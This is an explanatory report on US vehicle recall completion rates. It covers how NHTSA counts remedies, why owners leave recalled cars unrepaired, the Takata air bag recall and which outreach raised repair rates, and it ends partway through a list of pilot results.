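# Vehicle recall completion rates and over-the-air updates as a remedy

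## How a vehicle recall works and how completion is counted

In a vehicle recall, a manufacturer corrects a safety fault, free of charge, in vehicles it has already sold. In the United States, the Department of Transportation's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees recalls under a 1966 law. In 2023 the agency processed 1,000 recalls covering over 39 million vehicles and pieces of equipment, according to its *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025).

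The legal term for the correction made in a recall is "remedy." In most recalls, the owner has to take the car to a dealer, where a technician replaces a part, inspects it or loads new software (a dealer remedy). In a growing number, the manufacturer sends the software to the car over a cellular or Wi-Fi link (an over-the-air, or OTA, remedy). In both cases, the manufacturer periodically tells NHTSA how many vehicles it has corrected, and the agency uses those reports to calculate a completion rate. For light vehicles (cars, SUVs, minivans and light trucks), the rate is about six in ten roughly a year after repairs begin.

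### From defect to remedy

A recall begins when the manufacturer or the government finds that a vehicle has a safety-related defect or does not comply with a federal motor vehicle safety standard. The government's process is slower. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance* section, the Secretary of Transportation, for whom NHTSA acts, first notifies the manufacturer of an initial decision and the information behind it. The manufacturer and any other interested person can then argue that there is no defect, or that the defect does not affect safety. The agency can issue a final decision and order a recall only after they have had that chance. A manufacturer that in good faith finds such a defect or noncompliance itself must notify NHTSA and the owners without waiting for an order. It can also apply for an exemption by arguing that the fault is inconsequential to safety,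 and NHTSA rules on the application after inviting public comment.

Once a safety defect or noncompliance is determined to exist, the manufacturer has five working days to file a Part 573 report, named after its part of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020). The first version must identify the vehicles, describe the fault and its risk, and explain how the recalled vehicles differ from similar ones that the manufacturer left out. The manufacturer can add other items as it confirms them, including the number of vehicles, a chronology of the warranty claims and field reports that led to the decision, the plan for the remedy and the dates for sending letters. It must also estimate what percentage of the recalled vehicles have the defect, because a recall covers every vehicle that might have it. A manufacturer that files late risks civil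 penalties.

The manufacturer must then notify owners by first-class mail within 60 days of filing the Part 573 report. If no remedy exists yet, it must send an interim letter by that deadline and a second letter once the remedy is ready, so an owner may know about the defect for months before it can be repaired. The U.S. Code requires the letter to describe the defect, assess the risk, explain how to get the remedy and when it will be available, state that the remedy is free, and tell the owner how to complain to the government if the manufacturer or dealer fails to provide it.

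Manufacturers send recall notices to the owners listed in state registration records or, if those records don't identify an owner, to the most recent purchaser they know of. Companies that lease out vehicles must forward the notice to their lessees. In 2015 Congress told the Department of Transportation to write a rule adding electronic notice, but NHTSA's 2025 description of the process still refers to a letter. NHTSA reviews drafts of these letters before manufacturers send them. It also runs an online tool where anyone can enter a Vehicle Identification Number (VIN) to see whether that vehicle has a recall, and a 2013 NHTSA rule required certain manufacturers to offer a similar tool. If too few vehicles are brought in for repair, the agency can order a second notice. If that doesn't work, it can consider the severity of the defect and order more notices or require the manufacturer to take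 further steps to trace the owners.

The manufacturer may repair the vehicle, replace it with an identical or reasonably equivalent one, or refund the purchase price less depreciation. Under the U.S. Code, a manufacturer that chooses repair but fails to repair the vehicle adequately within a reasonable time must replace it or refund the owner. Failure to repair it adequately within 60 days of the owner bringing it in is prima facie evidence of unreasonable delay, though a visit before the date given in the recall letter does not start the 60 days. NHTSA can also order a manufacturer to speed up a slow programme if delay risks serious injury or death and extra parts suppliers or repair shops would help.

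Manufacturers do not have to provide the remedy free if the vehicle's first buyer bought it more than 15 calendar years before the recall notice. Owners who paid for the repair shortly before the recall can claim the money back, because every remedy programme must include a reimbursement plan.

### What the owner has to do

Nearly all of these duties fall on the manufacturer, and the duty to repair takes effect only when someone presents the vehicle. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, states in *Vehicle Safety* (2024) that federal law does not require individual owners to have a recalled vehicle repaired. An owner can ignore the recall letter and keep driving the car indefinitely.

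A dealer notified of a recall on a new car in its stock may not deliver the car to a buyer or lessee until it has been remedied. Rental companies face a similar ban, which the U.S. Code's *Definitions* section limits to vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds in rental fleets of 35 or more. The company must stop renting or selling the vehicle as soon as practicable and at most 24 hours after it receives the notice, or 48 hours if the notice covers more than 5,000 of its vehicles. If the notice specifies a temporary measure that eliminates the risk, the company may apply it and resume renting the vehicle before the final remedy exists, but it still may not sell the vehicle. Neither ban covers used cars outside rental fleets, so a car with an open recall (one whose owner has been notified but has not had the remedy done) can pass from one private owner to another.

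### The completion rate

The manufacturer must file a progress report for each of eight consecutive quarters, then one a year for three years. Congress set this schedule in November 2021. The earlier requirement was six quarters, the figure in NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates Report* (2021). The regulation had not been updated by January 2025, when FindLaw's copy still listed six, but NHTSA applies the longer period. A 2025 paperwork statement by the agency lists at least eight quarterly reports per recall.

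In each quarterly report, the manufacturer gives running totals of the vehicles in the recall, those it has repaired, those it inspected and found not to need repair, and those it could not reach, divided by reason (export, theft, scrapping, failure to receive the notice, or something else). Reports are due about a month after the quarter ends.

Under the regulation, the count starts in the quarter in which the manufacturer tells owners that a remedy is available, so it excludes any wait for parts. If a manufacturer files its Part 573 report in January and has no parts until the following January, its first quarterly report covers the quarter beginning that second January, and the quarterly series leaves out the year in which nobody could get a repair. The first quarter can be as short as one day, if a campaign opens on 31 March. The fifth report therefore describes a recall 12 to 15 months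 after the remedy became available, and the eighth describes it after 21 to 24 months.

NHTSA calculates the rate as follows:

**completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable) × 100**

Suppose a manufacturer recalls 100,000 vehicles. After five quarters, dealers have repaired 62,000, and the manufacturer has reported 8,000 as exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise out of reach. The denominator is 100,000 − 8,000 = 92,000, and the completion rate is 62,000 ÷ 92,000 = 67.4%. Without the deduction, the rate would be 62%. Of the 92,000 vehicles, 30,000 remain unrepaired.

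The numerator includes vehicles that a technician inspected and passed without repair, as well as vehicles returned to inventory. It counts work done, whether or not the work cured the fault. The denominator depends on which vehicles the manufacturer subtracts. Subtracting scrapped cars makes sense because nobody will drive them again. But the formula also has an open-ended "other" category, which might include cars whose owners never got the recall letter. Suppose 3,000 of the 8,000 vehicles subtracted in the example were still on the road with owners the manufacturer could not find. Then 33,000 unrepaired cars would be in use, and keeping the 3,000 in the denominator would give a completion rate of 62,000 ÷ 95,000 = 65.3%.

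The deduction also means that a rate can rise without any further repairs. If owners scrap another 5,000 of the unrepaired cars over the next three quarters, the denominator falls to 87,000 and the rate rises to 71.3%. For an old model, some of the late improvement in the rate may come from owners scrapping unrepaired cars.

When NHTSA combines several recalls into one completion rate, it uses a weighted average that counts every vehicle equally, so larger recalls have more influence. Its example uses two recalls that Fiat Chrysler issued in 2020. One covered roughly 700 vehicles and reached 100% completion, and the other covered roughly 3,000 and reached 86%. The weighted average is (700 + 2,580) ÷ 3,700, or about 89%. An unweighted average, which counts each recall equally, would be 93%.

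The gap can be much wider than that because recalls vary greatly in size. Of the 3,297 light-vehicle recalls from 2010 to 2022 that the agency analysed, more than a quarter covered fewer than 600 vehicles each, while the largest covered over 5 million. The weighted figure better indicates how many recalled cars remain unrepaired. The unweighted figure describes how the typical recall went, so a manufacturer with many small, successful recalls and one huge, failing one will have a high unweighted rate.

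NHTSA also publishes completion rates measured at different points in a recall. Its analytical reports, including the one from 2025, use the rate from the fifth quarterly report, or from an earlier report if the recall reached 100% sooner. The agency chose a single quarter because some manufacturers keep reporting long after the minimum period, and their recalls would otherwise look better just because they had more time. It excludes recalls that have not yet reached a fifth report and those that mix light and heavy vehicles, since it cannot separate the two.

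The 2021 law created a second series, NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates*, which gives the eighth-quarter rate for each recall with eight reports on file and covers both light and heavy vehicles. NHTSA's public *Recalls Data* dataset gives a third figure, the rate from the latest report on file. The same recall can therefore have three different published rates, all of them correct. Comparing one recall's fifth-quarter rate with another's eighth-quarter rate favors the second, which includes up to a year of extra repairs.

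### Limits of the data

All of these numbers come from the manufacturers. NHTSA says it cannot verify how many vehicles they have remedied or how many they have legitimately deducted as exported, stolen or scrapped. The quarterly reports give only totals, not records of individual cars that an auditor could check against dealers' files. This isn't evidence that manufacturers misreport, but the agency could not easily tell if one did.

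Manufacturers also report one number of repairs for the whole recall, with no breakdown by model year. In NHTSA's example, a recall of 100,000 vehicles from model years 2014 and 2015 might contain 99,000 of the older cars and 1,000 of the newer, or the reverse. About 55% of the recalls in the agency's 2025 analysis covered more than one model year, and it classifies each of these by its oldest vehicle. A recall made up almost entirely of new cars can therefore be counted among the old ones, which makes any estimate of the effect of age less accurate. There is no breakdown by model either, so a recall covering both the Ford Transit, which may be used for work, and the Ford Mustang, which may be driven only at weekends, has a single completion rate.

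NHTSA does not grade recalls by severity. It has tried to approximate severity by looking for words such as "crash" or "fire" in the description of the risk, but it concedes that the method is imperfect. A recall for a misprinted tire-pressure label can mention a crash, since an overinflated tire might burst, yet few owners would think the label worth a trip to the dealer. The agency has no data on the owners themselves, although it believes that their income, where they live, and how dangerous they think the defect is play a significant part in whether they bring the vehicle in. It also does not know what each repair would have cost the owner outside a recall.

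NHTSA considered thirteen factors for predicting completion rates and kept the three that predicted best: the manufacturer, the age of the oldest vehicle, and the delay between the Part 573 report and the remedy. The model's prediction was off by more than ten percentage points in about 39% of recalls. NHTSA infers that completion also depends on factors its data cannot identify. In the 2023 edition of its annual list, it tells readers not to compare completion rates across recalls or manufacturers, because parts shortages and delays affect some remedies and not others.

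Manufacturers do not have to separate vehicles repaired at a dealer from vehicles that received the remedy over the air in their quarterly reports. When a manufacturer offers both in the same recall, the completion rate combines them.

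## What share of recalled vehicles gets repaired

By the fifth quarterly report, the major manufacturers had remedied 61% of the light vehicles they recalled, according to a January 2025 NHTSA study. The study covers 3,297 recalls begun from 2010 to 2022 and 336,077,985 vehicles, counting a car once for each recall. The major manufacturers account for nearly all of those vehicles. If the 61% rate held across the whole study, up to 131 million repairs were still outstanding more than a year after owners could get them. The real number is smaller because the rate excludes scrapped, exported and stolen cars.

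### The rate from year to year

The worst year was 2015, when manufacturers remedied only 52% of the vehicles they recalled, partly because of huge recalls of Takata air bags in old cars. The best was 2022, at 69%, though NHTSA's 2021 report to Congress gave the same rate for 2018. The average for 2018 to 2022 was 62.1%, so the three years in between must have averaged less than that.

Five-year averages are steadier and have risen slowly. The major manufacturers averaged a 58.4% completion rate on recalls from 2012 to 2016, according to NHTSA's 2018 report to Congress, then 59.8% for 2014 to 2018 and 62.1% for 2018 to 2022.

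A single manufacturer's rate can change much more in a year. BMW's rate fell from 83.6% on its 2021 recalls to 29.5% on its 2022 recalls, while Toyota's rose from 57.4% to 90.3%. A few large recalls can largely determine a manufacturer's rate for the year. General Motors remedied 56% of the vehicles it recalled in 2014, but the unweighted average across its recalls was 78%, because a few of its larger campaigns had low completion rates.

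From 2018 to 2022, Subaru had the highest average completion rate of the major manufacturers, above 80%, and BMW had the lowest, at 49.0%. NHTSA does not conclude that Subaru runs recalls better, since the two companies recalled different cars for different faults.

### Older vehicles

Vehicle age is the strongest predictor of completion that NHTSA has found. In recalls from 2018 to 2022, manufacturers remedied 84.1% of vehicles when the oldest vehicle in the recall was at most three years old, 62.6% when it was four to nine, and 34.2% when it was ten or older.

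The study's two versions give the last two figures in opposite order. The version on NHTSA's website lists 34.2% for the middle group and 62.6% for the oldest, which contradicts the statement on the same page that rates decline with age. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), the edition with a formal report number, lists them in the order used here.

The 2021 report to Congress confirms that the website version of the 2025 study has the labels swapped. For recalls issued in 2018, NHTSA gave 66.2% for the middle group and 40.5% for the oldest, close to the 65.7% and 40.4% in the study's numbered edition.

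The youngest group's completion rate for 2018 recalls is 79.1% in the 2021 report and 88.9% in the 2025 study, and NHTSA does not explain the difference. The group's average rose from 79.1% for 2014–2018 to 84.1% for 2018–2022, but that may reflect a change in how the agency sorted recalls rather than more repairs.

The figure for the oldest group probably overstates the share of old cars that get repaired, because many of these recalls also cover newer cars, whose repairs raise the group's average.

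The decline also appears within a single model year. Recalls whose oldest car was a 2015 model had a completion rate of 74.6% if issued in 2018 and 42.1% if issued in 2022. In an appendix, NHTSA gives a second set of rates by model year that should match the first but differs from it by as much as 13 percentage points. That set shows a similar fall, from 71.0% to 37.6%.

In 2013, Toyota recalled both new and old Camrys. According to NHTSA, the completion rate was 88% for a recall of the 2013 model and 37% for a recall of the 2003 model.

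The 2021 report also estimates how much each year of age matters, using completion odds:

**completion odds = completion rate ÷ (100% − completion rate)**

The odds of repair are the share of recalled vehicles repaired divided by the share not repaired. According to NHTSA's model at the time, each additional year in the age of the oldest vehicle reduces those odds by 23%. The agency's example is a Honda recall of cars at least 14 years old that reached a 62% completion rate, or odds of about 62 ÷ 38 = 1.6. If the cars had been a year older, the expected odds would have been 1.6 × 0.77 = 1.2, and the expected completion rate 1.2 ÷ 2.2 = 55%.

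Each additional year in the age of a recall's oldest vehicle multiplies the odds of repair by 0.77. If a recall would otherwise reach 80% completion, making its oldest vehicle five years older lowers the odds from 4 to 4 × 0.77⁵ = 1.08, which is a rate of 52%. Making that vehicle ten years older lowers the odds to 0.29 and the rate to 23%.

NHTSA cautions that these calculations do not prove that age itself is the cause. Older cars have different owners and are usually out of warranty, and the data cannot separate those effects from age.

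### Waiting for a remedy

Completion is also lower when owners have to wait for a remedy. In the numbered edition of the 2025 study, the completion rate was about 67% when the manufacturer told owners within 60 days of its Part 573 report that a remedy was available, and about 45% when the remedy took a year or more. NHTSA's website version of the study gives about 80% and 50%.

The two versions also differ on the longest delay: 911 days in the numbered edition and nearly 500 in the other. The numbered edition is probably the better source, since it has the age groups in the right order. Its 67% also fits better with an overall rate of 61%, given that most recalls had a remedy within 60 days. In both versions, completion rates for the fastest and slowest remedies differ by more than 20 points.

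The quarterly count starts only when the remedy is available, so owners having had less time doesn't fully explain the gap. Owners may lose interest while they wait, or the recalls with long delays may involve cars that were less likely to be repaired anyway. The Takata recalls had both problems, with too few replacement parts and cars up to 20 years old.

NHTSA does not publish an estimate of the effect of delay that holds vehicle age constant. It also cannot tell whether owners respond differently when a manufacturer releases a remedy in phases than when it has no remedy to offer. The 22-point gap is therefore a difference between two groups of recalls, so a manufacturer that cut its delay from a year to 60 days might gain much less than 22 points.

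### How well NHTSA can predict the rate

NHTSA tried eight types of model for predicting a recall's fifth-quarter rate from manufacturer, vehicle age and delay. It compared them by five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests each type of model on each part after training it on the other four. Gradient boosted regression was the most accurate.

Gradient boosting combines many small decision trees. Each tree sorts the recalls into groups with a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the oldest car is more than six years old, and gives every recall in a group the same prediction. A single tree is not very accurate, so the method trains a second tree to predict the errors of the first, a third to predict the errors that remain, and so on. The final prediction is the sum of the trees' predictions.

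The three factors can combine in 3,024 ways. NHTSA ran the model on every combination and put the results in a lookup table, which its staff can use to check whether a recall's actual rate is below the expected rate.

The model's predictions were within ten percentage points of the actual completion rate for 61% of recalls (65% for major manufacturers). That is a generous margin. If the model predicts 60% for a recall of 500,000 vehicles, any result from 50% to 70% counts as correct, a range of 100,000 vehicles. NHTSA measured accuracy on the same 3,297 recalls it used to build the model, and it does not state whether the predictions came from the cross-validation tests. If they did not, the model would probably do worse on new recalls.

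Most of the poor predictions may involve small recalls. NHTSA gave every vehicle equal weight when it trained the model, so a recall of 5 million vehicles counted as much as about 8,000 recalls of 600, but it gave every recall equal weight when it measured accuracy. A model trained this way will tend to fit large recalls best, and NHTSA reports that many of the poor predictions came from smaller manufacturers.

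The agency expects the model to improve as it adds more recalls, but it has not. The 2018 version was within ten points for 63% of all recalls and 73% of those by major manufacturers, compared with 61% and 70% for the 2021 version. The 2025 version uses about 50% more recalls than the 2021 version and a more flexible method, but it does no better overall and slightly worse for major manufacturers. NHTSA warned in 2021 that small differences between versions don't necessarily mean that one fits better than another. Even so, the lack of progress suggests that the available information, rather than the method, limits the model's accuracy.

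NHTSA does have data on which part of the car is defective, and the 2021 model used this in place of delay. Among recalls from 2014 to 2018, the completion rate was 60% to 70% for most component types, but only 51.5% for electrical systems and 45.5% for suspensions.

The 2021 model also predicted that a manufacturer's completion rate would vary with the type of part recalled. General Motors had the highest predicted rates for suspension recalls, and Honda had the highest for engine and cooling recalls. Predicted rates for suspension recalls ranged from 77% to 96% across manufacturers for new cars, and from 4% to 20% for 20-year-old cars.

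In the 2025 study, 2,515 recalls, about three-quarters of the total, covered only vehicles up to four years old. Of these, 552 (22%) had completion rates below 75%. It is not clear from NHTSA's data why these recalls did poorly when most recalls of young cars did well.

### Differences between individual recalls

NHTSA's annual list of eighth-quarter rates for 2025 shows how much completion rates differ between recalls. The table below includes every recall of more than 500,000 vehicles except Tesla's, which come later because Tesla delivers most of its recall repairs over the air.

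| Manufacturer | Recall number | Vehicles recalled | Eighth-quarter rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 23V420 | 691,133 | 99.1% |
| General Motors | 22V903 | 740,108 | 96.7% |
| Ford | 22V859 | 521,746 | 86.2% |
| Hyundai | 23V181 | 584,784 | 85.0% |
| Honda | 23V431 | 1,209,673 | 84.0% |
| General Motors | 23V339 | 668,187 | 79.3% |
| Honda | 23V228 | 616,128 | 47.8% |
| Ford | 23V162 | 1,280,726 | 39.2% |
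| Nissan | 23V093 | 712,458 | 30.3% |

The list does not include the defect, the age of the cars or the type of remedy. Ford and General Motors may have sent software over the air in the two recalls at the top, which would make those recalls a poor guide to dealer repairs. The rates for the other seven range from 30.3% to 86.2%, and their average, weighted by the number of vehicles recalled, is about 63%.

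Up to 780,000 vehicles in Ford's largest recall and up to 500,000 in Nissan's had not been repaired after eight quarters, though some of them may no longer exist. Recall size does not explain the difference in completion rates, since Honda's largest recall was almost as big as Ford's but was completed at more than twice the rate.

Completion rates vary even more among recalls of just under 500,000 vehicles. A Nissan recall of 404,690 vehicles reached only 16.1%, a Mercedes-Benz recall of 350,294 reached 45.6%, and a Chrysler recall of 331,401 reached 89.0%.

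Rates can also differ widely within one company. Ford's completion rate was 99.1% in one recall and 17.1% in another, which covered 231,942 vehicles. All nine of Toyota's recalls on the list reached at least 90%, although the largest covered only 152,927 vehicles and the cars may have been newer.

### Repairs after the fifth quarter

Recalls do not expire, so owners can still bring in vehicles after the manufacturer stops reporting. The best official evidence on late repairs is a footnote in NHTSA's 2018 report to Congress. In its first report to Congress, in 2017, the agency had found an overall completion rate of 67%, using the latest quarterly report on file for each recall, the sixth or later. When it recalculated the rate for the same recalls using the fifth quarterly report, it got 60%.

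The completion rate therefore rose seven percentage points in later reports. If all of that increase came from repairs, about one in six of the vehicles still unrepaired at the fifth quarter were repaired later. Some of the increase may instead come from scrapped cars dropping out of the count.

The seven-point difference is also a reason for caution about a newer, higher figure. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), a report to Congress, gives an average of 65.8% for recalls begun from 2012 to 2022, almost five points above the 61% in the 2025 study. Both cover mostly the same recalls, so the higher figure is unlikely to reflect a real improvement.

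The 2026 figure covers vehicle recalls in general, while the 2025 study covered only light vehicles. The 2026 figure also includes every recall with at least five quarterly reports, and NHTSA does not state whether the rate comes from the fifth report or a later one. If it comes from later reports, the extra time for repairs could account for most of the difference.

Neither report shows how many vehicles come in for repair after the eighth quarter. NHTSA should eventually be able to calculate this from the annual reports that manufacturers now have to file.

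According to Digital Dealer's *Recalls Were Up in 2025, but So Were Completed Repairs* (2026), data from Recall Masters, which sells recall services to dealers, show long-term completion rates leveling off between 75% and 87%. This range is well above NHTSA's averages, and Recall Masters has a commercial interest in recalls, so its data are weaker evidence than the agency's figures.

Any long-run completion rate also depends on how many vehicles the manufacturer classifies as unreachable. In the Takata recalls, manufacturers classified up to 30% of some groups of older vehicles this way. Some of these vehicles may still be in use. NHTSA reports that states have different rules for recording scrapped cars, and that inconsistent records can lead manufacturers to misclassify vehicles as unreachable.

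A 30% deduction for unreachable vehicles can greatly raise the completion rate. A manufacturer that recalls 100,000 old cars, repairs 60,000 and reports 30,000 as unreachable has a completion rate of 86%, near the top of the Recall Masters range. If half of those 30,000 cars are still on the road, the rate should be 71%.

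## Why owners do not return for repairs, and what has raised the rate

Owners of older cars and owners who have had to wait for a remedy are less likely to get a recall repair, but NHTSA's completion data don't show why. Most of the evidence on the reasons comes from interviews and surveys. GAO interviewed manufacturers, dealers, regulators and safety groups for its 2024 report, and NHTSA used owner surveys and interviews for its 2026 report to Congress. Both reports rely heavily on the Takata air bag recall, the largest in US history, because it led manufacturers to try methods they rarely use in other recalls.

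### GAO's five factors

GAO reviewed ten years of literature on why owners do or do not have recalled vehicles repaired, and sorted the studies into five groups. It also interviewed NHTSA and 27 other organizations, eight of them manufacturers, and counted how many mentioned each factor.

| Factor | Literature groups (of 5) | Interviewees (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience | 5 | 24 |
| Owner's perception of the risk | 5 | 13 |
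| Owner's awareness of the recall | 0 | 16 |
| Availability of parts | 3 | 11 |
| Age of the vehicle | 4 | 10 |
| Quality of contact information | 3 | 8 |
| Relationship with a dealer | 3 | 8 |
| Quality of recall notices | 3 | 5 |
| Upselling at the dealer | 0 | 8 |

GAO calls the first five factors primary. The counts show how often people mention a factor, not how many repairs it prevents. The factors also overlap. Poor contact information is one reason owners are unaware of a recall, and not having a relationship with a dealer is one reason old cars go unrepaired.

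NHTSA heard most of these reasons in focus groups it held in 2019 with 189 participants, drawn from the general population, people who had experienced a Takata recall, and Hispanic consumers. Participants described the same problems with awareness, risk and convenience. Some also feared that a dealer would try to sell them other work, or wrongly believed they would have to pay for the recall repair.

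NHTSA ran the groups to update an advertising campaign, so its proposals were about communication, even for owners who lived far from a dealer. When GAO published its report, NHTSA had not repeated the research and had no plans to. GAO recommended that NHTSA study the factors regularly, and the agency agreed.

### Where a recalled car is lost

The manufacturer first has to find the owner. Most manufacturers buy registration data that other companies collect from state departments of motor vehicles. States record different details, and when two records give different addresses, the data company's software may be unable to determine which one is current. According to NHTSA, up to 30% of the unrepaired vehicles in older recalls change owner or address each year, yet most manufacturers do not regularly look for new owners while a recall is under way.

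Canvassers in one door-to-door pilot found that nearly half of the registration information was wrong, mostly because owners had moved or sold the car. Another manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with open recalls might not be receiving its notices, even when it used certified mail.

Owners who do receive a letter may ignore it. The Independent Monitor, who oversaw the Takata recalls, interviewed owners who had received several notices without acting on them, and many could not remember getting any. Others thought the letters were scams or advertising because they looked like mass mailings. Few owners check for recalls themselves. Only 18% of the people NHTSA surveyed in 2019 had ever used its website to do so.

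Some owners read the letter but underestimate the danger. Takata inflators can explode and throw metal into the cabin, but many of the owners the Monitor interviewed thought the air bag might simply fail to inflate, or that a seat belt would protect them. The literature GAO reviewed suggests that owners take some parts of a car more seriously than others. Recalls of fuel systems and electronic stability control had higher completion rates than recalls of seats.

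An owner who wants the repair may find that the dealer doesn't have the part. A consumer safety group told GAO that drawn-out recalls are very frustrating for owners, and one respondent to GAO's survey said that some owners lose interest before the part arrives. A car-rental association also called the lack of parts one of the biggest barriers to repairing its members' vehicles.

Even when the part is in stock, a free repair takes the owner's time. In a 2018 survey by the Takata Monitor, 40% of owners gave inconvenience as their main reason for not dealing with a recall. A 2024 survey by the advisory firm Stout found about the same share among owners of older vehicles with open recalls.

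Only half of the Monitor's respondents were willing to travel up to 10 miles for a recall repair, and 38% would wait at most two hours. For a household with one car, or a tradesperson who works out of a van, a day at the dealer can mean lost wages. According to NHTSA's focus groups, how far owners will travel and how long they will wait depend on how serious they think the defect is.

Most of these problems get worse as a car ages. When the car is sold, the manufacturer's address for the owner goes out of date. The new owner may never have dealt with a franchised dealer, and normally only franchised dealers do recall repairs. About 90% of vehicles regularly go to independent repair shops, but the Takata Monitor's survey of 715 such shops found that many do not check for recalls because they lack the time or staff.

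Owners of older cars also have lower incomes on average and are more likely to have trouble reading a letter in English. One manufacturer told GAO that Hispanic owners had lower completion rates and suggested that language barriers at dealerships and fears about immigration status were part of the reason. The strong statistical effect of a car's age probably combines all of these causes, so fixing only one of them, for example with a clearer letter, may do little to raise completion rates for old cars.

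### The Takata recall

An air-bag inflator burns a propellant to fill the bag with gas. In Takata's recalled inflators, years of heat and humidity can degrade the propellant so that it burns too fast and bursts the metal housing, even in a minor crash. The US recall covers about 67 million inflators in tens of millions of vehicles made by 19 manufacturers.

Mercedes-Benz had remedied 12.2% of the vehicles in its Takata recalls by the fifth quarterly report, compared with 70.2% in its other recalls, according to NHTSA. Every major manufacturer with Takata recalls except Land Rover had a lower completion rate for them than for its other recalls.

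In November 2015, when replacement inflators were scarce and many of the cars were old, NHTSA issued a Coordinated Remedy Order, which let it manage the supply of parts across the industry. The agency grouped the vehicles by age and exposure to heat and humidity, and the riskiest groups got parts first. In its *Takata Recall Spotlight*, NHTSA asked other owners for patience and explained that a car that spent only its winters in a hot, humid place had not had the same continuous exposure as one driven there all year.

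Manufacturers also had to do far more than send a letter. GAO reports that they contacted owners at least monthly by certified mail, postcard, email, phone and social media, in English, Spanish and sometimes other languages. Their messages used pictures and blunt wording to convey the danger. They offered free towing, loaner cars, shuttles and mobile repair at the owner's home or workplace. They also worked with DMVs, independent repair shops, used-car dealers, auction houses and insurers. Until December 2020, the Independent Monitor checked compliance and studied which methods worked.

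Repairs sped up. Manufacturers had replaced 11.4 million inflators by October 2016, according to NHTSA. The agency reported that during 2018 the average repair rate rose by 30% and the number of unrepaired vehicles in the three highest-priority groups fell by half. Manufacturers made another 7.5 million repairs in 2019 and nearly 5 million in 2020.

The recall was growing at the same time. Automotive Fleet's *16.7M Takata Air Bags Remain on the Roads* (2018) reports 16.7 million unrepaired inflators at the end of that year, when the recall covered about 50 million. NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021) reports about 67 million under recall, of which manufacturers had repaired or otherwise accounted for about 50 million. That left about 17 million, roughly the same number as two years earlier, despite more than 12 million repairs in between.

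By January 2024 the manufacturers had a completion rate of almost 80%, which GAO credits to the extra outreach and accommodations. That is high for such old vehicles, but it took more than eight years, so it isn't comparable to the 61% that major manufacturers average after five quarters. The supply of parts also improved over those years, and nobody has separated its effect from that of outreach.

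The 80% is also a share of a reduced total. CarPro's *Takata Airbag Updates and Recall Guide* (2025) cites NHTSA data showing that manufacturers had repaired 69% of the recalled air bags. Both percentages could be right if manufacturers had excluded about 9 million of the 67 million recalled inflators as scrapped, exported or unreachable. The 46 million repaired would then be 69% of all 67 million and 80% of the remaining 58 million.

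The most recent count of unrepaired vehicles comes from a safety advocate's press release. *Drivers Urged to Exercise Caution This Thanksgiving* (Cox, 2026) cites NHTSA as saying that more than six million older vehicles still have defective Takata air bags. Cox has written a book attacking the industry over these air bags, but the number is plausible. An 80% completion rate on 58 million inflators in early 2024 would leave about 12 million unrepaired, or nearly 9 million vehicles at the 2018 average of 1.35 inflators per vehicle. Manufacturers have had almost three more years to repair them.

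El Cronista's *Takata recall warning* reports that, by NHTSA's count, exploding Takata inflators have killed 28 people in the United States and allegedly injured at least 400. Deaths can take years to enter the count. NHTSA did not confirm a 2018 death in Alabama until September 2024, according to Claims Journal (2024).

In November 2026, Honda and Toyota recalled about 1.12 million more US vehicles over Takata airbags, according to Potter's *Honda And Toyota Recall 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Risk*. NHTSA calls these recalls proactive, based on long-term monitoring of inflators. Honda's 810,592 cars are from 2012 and 2013, and the company planned to start by sending interim letters in December. Their owners will have to wait for a remedy, as many of the first Takata owners did.

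Some owners do not respond even to repeated contact. Ford sent one owner more than a hundred notices and several text messages, and a canvasser visited the home, before a fatal crash in the unrepaired vehicle, according to Claims Journal (2022). Ford's completion rate was 97% at the time. Honda tried more than 300 times to reach the owner of a 2002 Accord recalled in 2011, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. Confirms Another Honda Death from Faulty Air Bag* (2022). The owner, who had bought the car in 2008, never had it repaired, and it was later in a fatal crash in Kentucky.

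These two cases come from the manufacturers, who have reason to show that they tried to reach owners. Neither case shows whether the messages reached the right person. If they did, more letters would probably not have helped.

### What manufacturers credit for higher rates

Seven of the eight manufacturers that GAO interviewed said that working with outside organizations had raised their completion rates. One reported gains of 5% to 40%, depending on the partner. Another reported an increase of 150% to 350% after state DMVs sent recall notices. A third manufacturer used a contractor's mobile team for 31% of its monthly repairs.

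All three figures come from the manufacturers, and none has a control group of similar owners who did not get the letter or the home visit. Without one, the manufacturers can't tell how many of the owners they contacted would have come in anyway. The 31% is the mobile team's share of repairs, not an increase in repairs, and some of those owners might have gone to a dealer if there had been no mobile team.

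The 150% to 350% increase probably refers to the number of repairs in the weeks after a mailing. It also cannot be an increase in a recall's overall completion rate, since a recall at 60% could rise by at most two-thirds before reaching 100%. Suppose that 2% of the remaining owners normally respond to a letter and that a DMV letter raises the response by 350%, to 9%. If the recall stood at 60% completion, the ordinary letter would bring it to 60.8% and the DMV letter to 63.6%, a real improvement but much smaller than 350% sounds.

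However, NHTSA reported that DMV letters helped to double, and in some cases triple, repair rates for high-risk Takata vehicles in Florida, Louisiana, New York and Virginia. By November 2020, 18 states had taken part and had written to the owners of more than 6.5 million vehicles. Owners may trust a letter from the state more than one from a company that sells cars. The letters could also raise repair rates because each one is an additional reminder. The published results do not distinguish between the two explanations.

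NHTSA gave grants to California, Maryland, Ohio and Texas to tell owners about open recalls when they renewed their registration or had their vehicle inspected. Maryland reported that, by the end of the programme, owners had completed repairs for about 37% of the recalls in its notices. Almost half of those repairs were for recalls at least two years old. GAO infers that the notices reached people who had not known about the recall.

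Across all four states, the notices covered 9.5 million open recalls, and owners had nearly 2 million of them (about 21%) repaired, according to NHTSA. The notices probably caused many of these repairs, since few owners bring in a car so late in a recall. The exact effect of the notices is unknown because there was no comparison group of owners who didn't get one.

Most of the other results in NHTSA's report come from single pilots in the Takata recalls:

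- **Toll agency:** Virginia's E-ZPass sent about 37,000 emails to account holders with open Takata recalls. Completion was eight to ten times higher than with other outreach.
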